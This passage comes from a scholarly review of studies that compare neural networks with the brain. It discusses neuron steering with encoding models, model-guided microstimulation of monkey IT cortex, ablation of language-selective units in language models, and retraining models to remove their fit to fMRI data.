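A simpler explanation is that the language network responds more to odd sentences. Tuckute and colleagues had other people rate the sentences, and among the original 1,000, the ones rated as more common produced weaker responses (r = −0.41). Responses were strongest for sentences of middling grammaticality and plausibility, which are odd but still recognisable as language. Encoding models based on surprisal alone predicted responses much less accurately than those based on GPT2-XL's activations. But Tuckute and colleagues did not use the surprisal models to choose sentences, and simply picking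 sentences that people find unusual might also have raised activity.

The researchers also tested two more people on sentences altered word by word to change the predicted response, rather than taken from existing texts. The sentences meant to raise activity raised it by 57 percent, but those meant to lower it did not. Many of the altered sentences resembled lists of words, which the encoding model had not seen in training.

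### Why steering needs little resemblance

A model can steer a neuron without having much in common with it. Let f(x) be the neuron's response to image x, and let g(x) be the model's prediction. If we change the image by a small step of size ε in the direction that raises g fastest, the neuron's response changes by about

ε × |∇f| × cos θ

where |∇f| is the steepest possible rate of increase in f, and θ is the angle between the direction that raises g fastest and the direction that raises f fastest. The response goes up whenever θ is less than 90 degrees. Suppose the neuron computes 3a + 4b from two image features, and the model contains only a. A step of one unit along a raises the response by 3, compared with 5 for the best possible step. The model achieves 60 percent of the maximum effect although it lacks the feature that matters more to the neuron.

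Similarly, someone with a table of past dial settings and temperatures can heat a room to 20 degrees without knowing whether the boiler burns gas or oil. DiCarlo told MIT News that the model in the V4 study is "already useful" whether or not anyone understands how it works. Colaço and colleagues cite the same study as a striking predictive success, but argue that predictive success alone is not enough to assume that a model explains the visual system. Tuckute and colleagues claim that GPT2-XL and the brain are similar at the level of representations, but say that this similarity need not extend to how each system is implemented.

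Steering is still better evidence than an equally good score on ordinary held-out images. A search for the highest predicted response also tends to find stimuli for which the prediction is too high. If the model relied on a confound in the original photographs, the search would probably exaggerate the confounding feature without increasing the neuron's response. Successful steering therefore makes some explanations of the original fit less likely, especially when the experimenter has to control many neurons at once. But both studies mainly support the claim that the model predicts accurately over a wider range of stimuli. To support a particular mechanism, researchers would have to show that models with other mechanisms steer less well. Tuckute and colleagues found that BERT-large, which uses the words on both sides of each word, also accurately predicted their original data, so their result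 is unlikely to depend on GPT2-XL's word-by-word processing.

### Stimulating and silencing inferior temporal cortex

In the steering experiments, the animal's or person's brain processes the stimulus without interference. Direct interventions alter that processing and test whether a model can predict the effects. Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo (2018), in *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex*, silenced small patches of monkey IT and found selective deficits in object recognition, which they proposed as a new constraint on models.

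An ordinary encoding model cannot predict such deficits, because it does not specify which units to change. Suppose a regression predicts a neuron's response as the sum of two units' activations, a₁ + a₂. To imitate an increase of 10 in the neuron's response, we could add 10 to the first unit, 10 to the second or 5 to each, and the network's later layers might respond differently in each case. Electric current also spreads to neighbouring neurons, but the units in most networks have no positions on a cortical surface. The linking hypothesis therefore has to specify where each recording site lies in the model and how an intervention spreads from there.

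Topographic networks, which place their units on a flat sheet, make it possible to predict the effects of physical interventions on the brain. In *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024) added modules that translate a physical intervention into changes in the units, and compared the predictions with the effects of interventions in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) used the approach to plan new experiments in two monkeys.

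Mehrer and colleagues trained their networks without labels, adding a penalty for each layer:

penalty = 1 − Corr(r, D), with D = 1/(d + 1)

For each pair of nearby units, r is the correlation between their responses across images and d is the distance between them on the sheet. The penalty is small when closer units respond more alike. A network was linked to a monkey by showing both the same images and moving a simulated grid of 64 electrodes around the sheet until its responses best matched those of the real electrodes. This paired each electrode with one place in the model.

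They modelled electrical stimulation as an increase in activity that fades with distance:

Δr(d) = min(r₀ + γf, 200) × exp(−d/λ)

Here r₀ is a baseline rate of 30 spikes per second, f is the rate of the electrical pulses, γ converts pulses into spikes, and λ is a distance that grows with the current. If the first factor is 100 and λ is 1 millimetre, activity rises by 100 spikes per second at the electrode, by 37 at 1 millimetre away and by 14 at 2 millimetres. The settings came from earlier physiological studies.

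In each trial, a monkey saw an image and chose which of two alternatives matched it. The image came from a sequence of seven that changed gradually from one alternative to the other. Each sequence was designed so that the target site's response would rise along it, so stimulating the site should bias the monkey towards one end. The predicted and observed shifts in choice correlated at 0.53 across sites, although the model tended to overestimate them. In a second experiment, stimulation at sites chosen with the model shifted one monkey's choices significantly in the intended direction (p = 0.043). The other monkey's recordings had deteriorated too much to repeat the test.

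This comes closer than regression to meeting the requirement of causal abstraction that matching changes in two systems lead to matching results. It is modest evidence that the two systems share a causal organisation between IT and the monkey's choice, but it provides little information about how V4 drives IT. The direction of the shift is also easy to predict without a network, since Mehrer and colleagues built each sequence from the site's recorded responses. The network adds a prediction of which sites will produce large shifts. A simple rule, such as choosing the sites with the most selective responses, might predict some of those differences too, so it would be useful to compare it with the network in future experiments.

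### Disabling a model's language units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for a counterpart of the human language network in 18 language models, using the same contrast that locates it in people. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then ranked its units by t-value, the difference in average activation between the two conditions divided by the estimated uncertainty of that difference. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, the top 1 percent is about 1,311 of 131,072 units.

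In ten of the models, disabling the most language-selective 0.125 percent of units lowered performance on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of randomly chosen units. With the top 1 percent disabled, models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" produced gibberish. The language-selective units also responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, equations or computer code, as the human language network does. When the regression used only a small number of units, language-selective units predicted human brain responses better than random ones.

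In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) question whether the damage shows that these units form a language network. Setting a unit to zero can disrupt a model because the later layers have never received such a value. Models also contain a few outlier units with activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding these values can severely impair the model. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the language contrast picks out such units. Ranking units by t-value partly addresses this concern, because larger activations alone do not raise a unit's t-value. But a few outliers among the chosen units could still cause much of the damage, and a random control set would seldom include them. A better control would use units with activations similar in size to those of the chosen units.

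Other studies also show that the choice of units and controls matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports a smaller effect for units that respond to particular grammatical constructions. Disabling the top 1 percent lowered performance by an average of 7.61 percent, compared with 1.68 percent for random units. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) locates Chinese-selective and English-selective units in 17 models by estimating how much each unit affects the model's errors. Disabling the Chinese-selective units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but the corresponding result for English was unreliable. The asymmetry reversed when the researchers selected units by a different method. A unit can be very active during a task without contributing much to it, so choosing units by comparing their activity may pick out the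 wrong ones.

Hanna and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to perform a task, for each of ten tasks in five models. Instead of setting units to zero, they tested each candidate by giving all the other connections activations from a contrasting input, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". They kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85 percent of performance. If models had a single language network, circuits for different grammatical tasks should share many connections. The typical overlap (shared connections divided by all the connections in either circuit) was 0.15 between two formal language tasks, which included grammar and word meaning, and 0.11 between a formal task and one that required reasoning or knowledge of the world. However, circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than they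 performed the reasoning and knowledge tasks, so formal tasks may share some mechanism that the overlap does not capture.

The comparison with brain damage is also incomplete. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that brain damage can separate language from reasoning in people but that this does not happen in language models, because a model that cannot understand its input fails every task presented in words. Testing damaged models on equations without words would be fairer. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used contrasts designed for other human brain networks, and found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models and for reasoning about beliefs in four. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports broader evidence, from 20 models, that reasoning about beliefs and understanding implied meanings share units. But its control disabled the least active units, and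 disabling those would probably do little harm.

These experiments support the claim that some of the model's units matter especially for language. Together with the similar response patterns, they are some evidence that the model and the brain share a functional division, but not that the units carry out the same steps as neurons in the language network.

### Training a model to lose its fit to the brain

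In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva tried to remove language models' resemblance to the brain and measure what the models lost. They retrained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama using fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio programme. The models continued training to predict words while an added output stage learned to predict the brain responses. The researchers reversed the sign of the training signal that this stage sent back to the model, so the stage got better at using any information about brain responses, and the model changed to remove that information.

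The control models went through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order. This controls for the extra exposure to the text and for much of the disruption caused by the reversed signal. Merlin and Toneva compared a pair of models only if brain prediction had fallen significantly and the two models did not differ significantly in word prediction. For BERT and the Harry Potter data, pairs trained on six of the eight participants qualified. The paired models may still differ in word prediction, because a non-significant difference does not show that they are equal.

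Across more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning, reasoning and other abilities, the control models beat the misaligned ones significantly more often than the reverse. The result was clear for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it narrowly missed significance with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the radio stories, where the training had reduced the fit to brain data less. The tests used small classifiers trained to read information, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. They show that less information about language could be read from the misaligned models' activations, but they don't directly show that those models used language worse.

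Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is important for linguistic competence, but the shuffled control does not rule out another explanation. Real brain responses vary with word meanings, grammar and other features of the text, so training a model to remove the information that predicts them will remove some of those features. Shuffled responses have no consistent relation to the text, so the same training has much less to remove. Erasing the information that predicts any other rich description of the text, such as the activations of a translation system, might do the same damage. Without a control that tests this, the experiment shows only that features which predict brain responses are also useful for language tests, as we would expect from Antonello and Huth's account of generally useful features.

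They also trained models to predict brain responses better, and these models beat the controls in every setting. But this comparison changed two things at once, because the brain-trained models had real brain data and no reversed signal, while the controls had shuffled data and the reversed signal. Comparing the brain-trained models with the original models, before any retraining, is more informative. The brain-trained models did better in most settings, but the originals did better in some.
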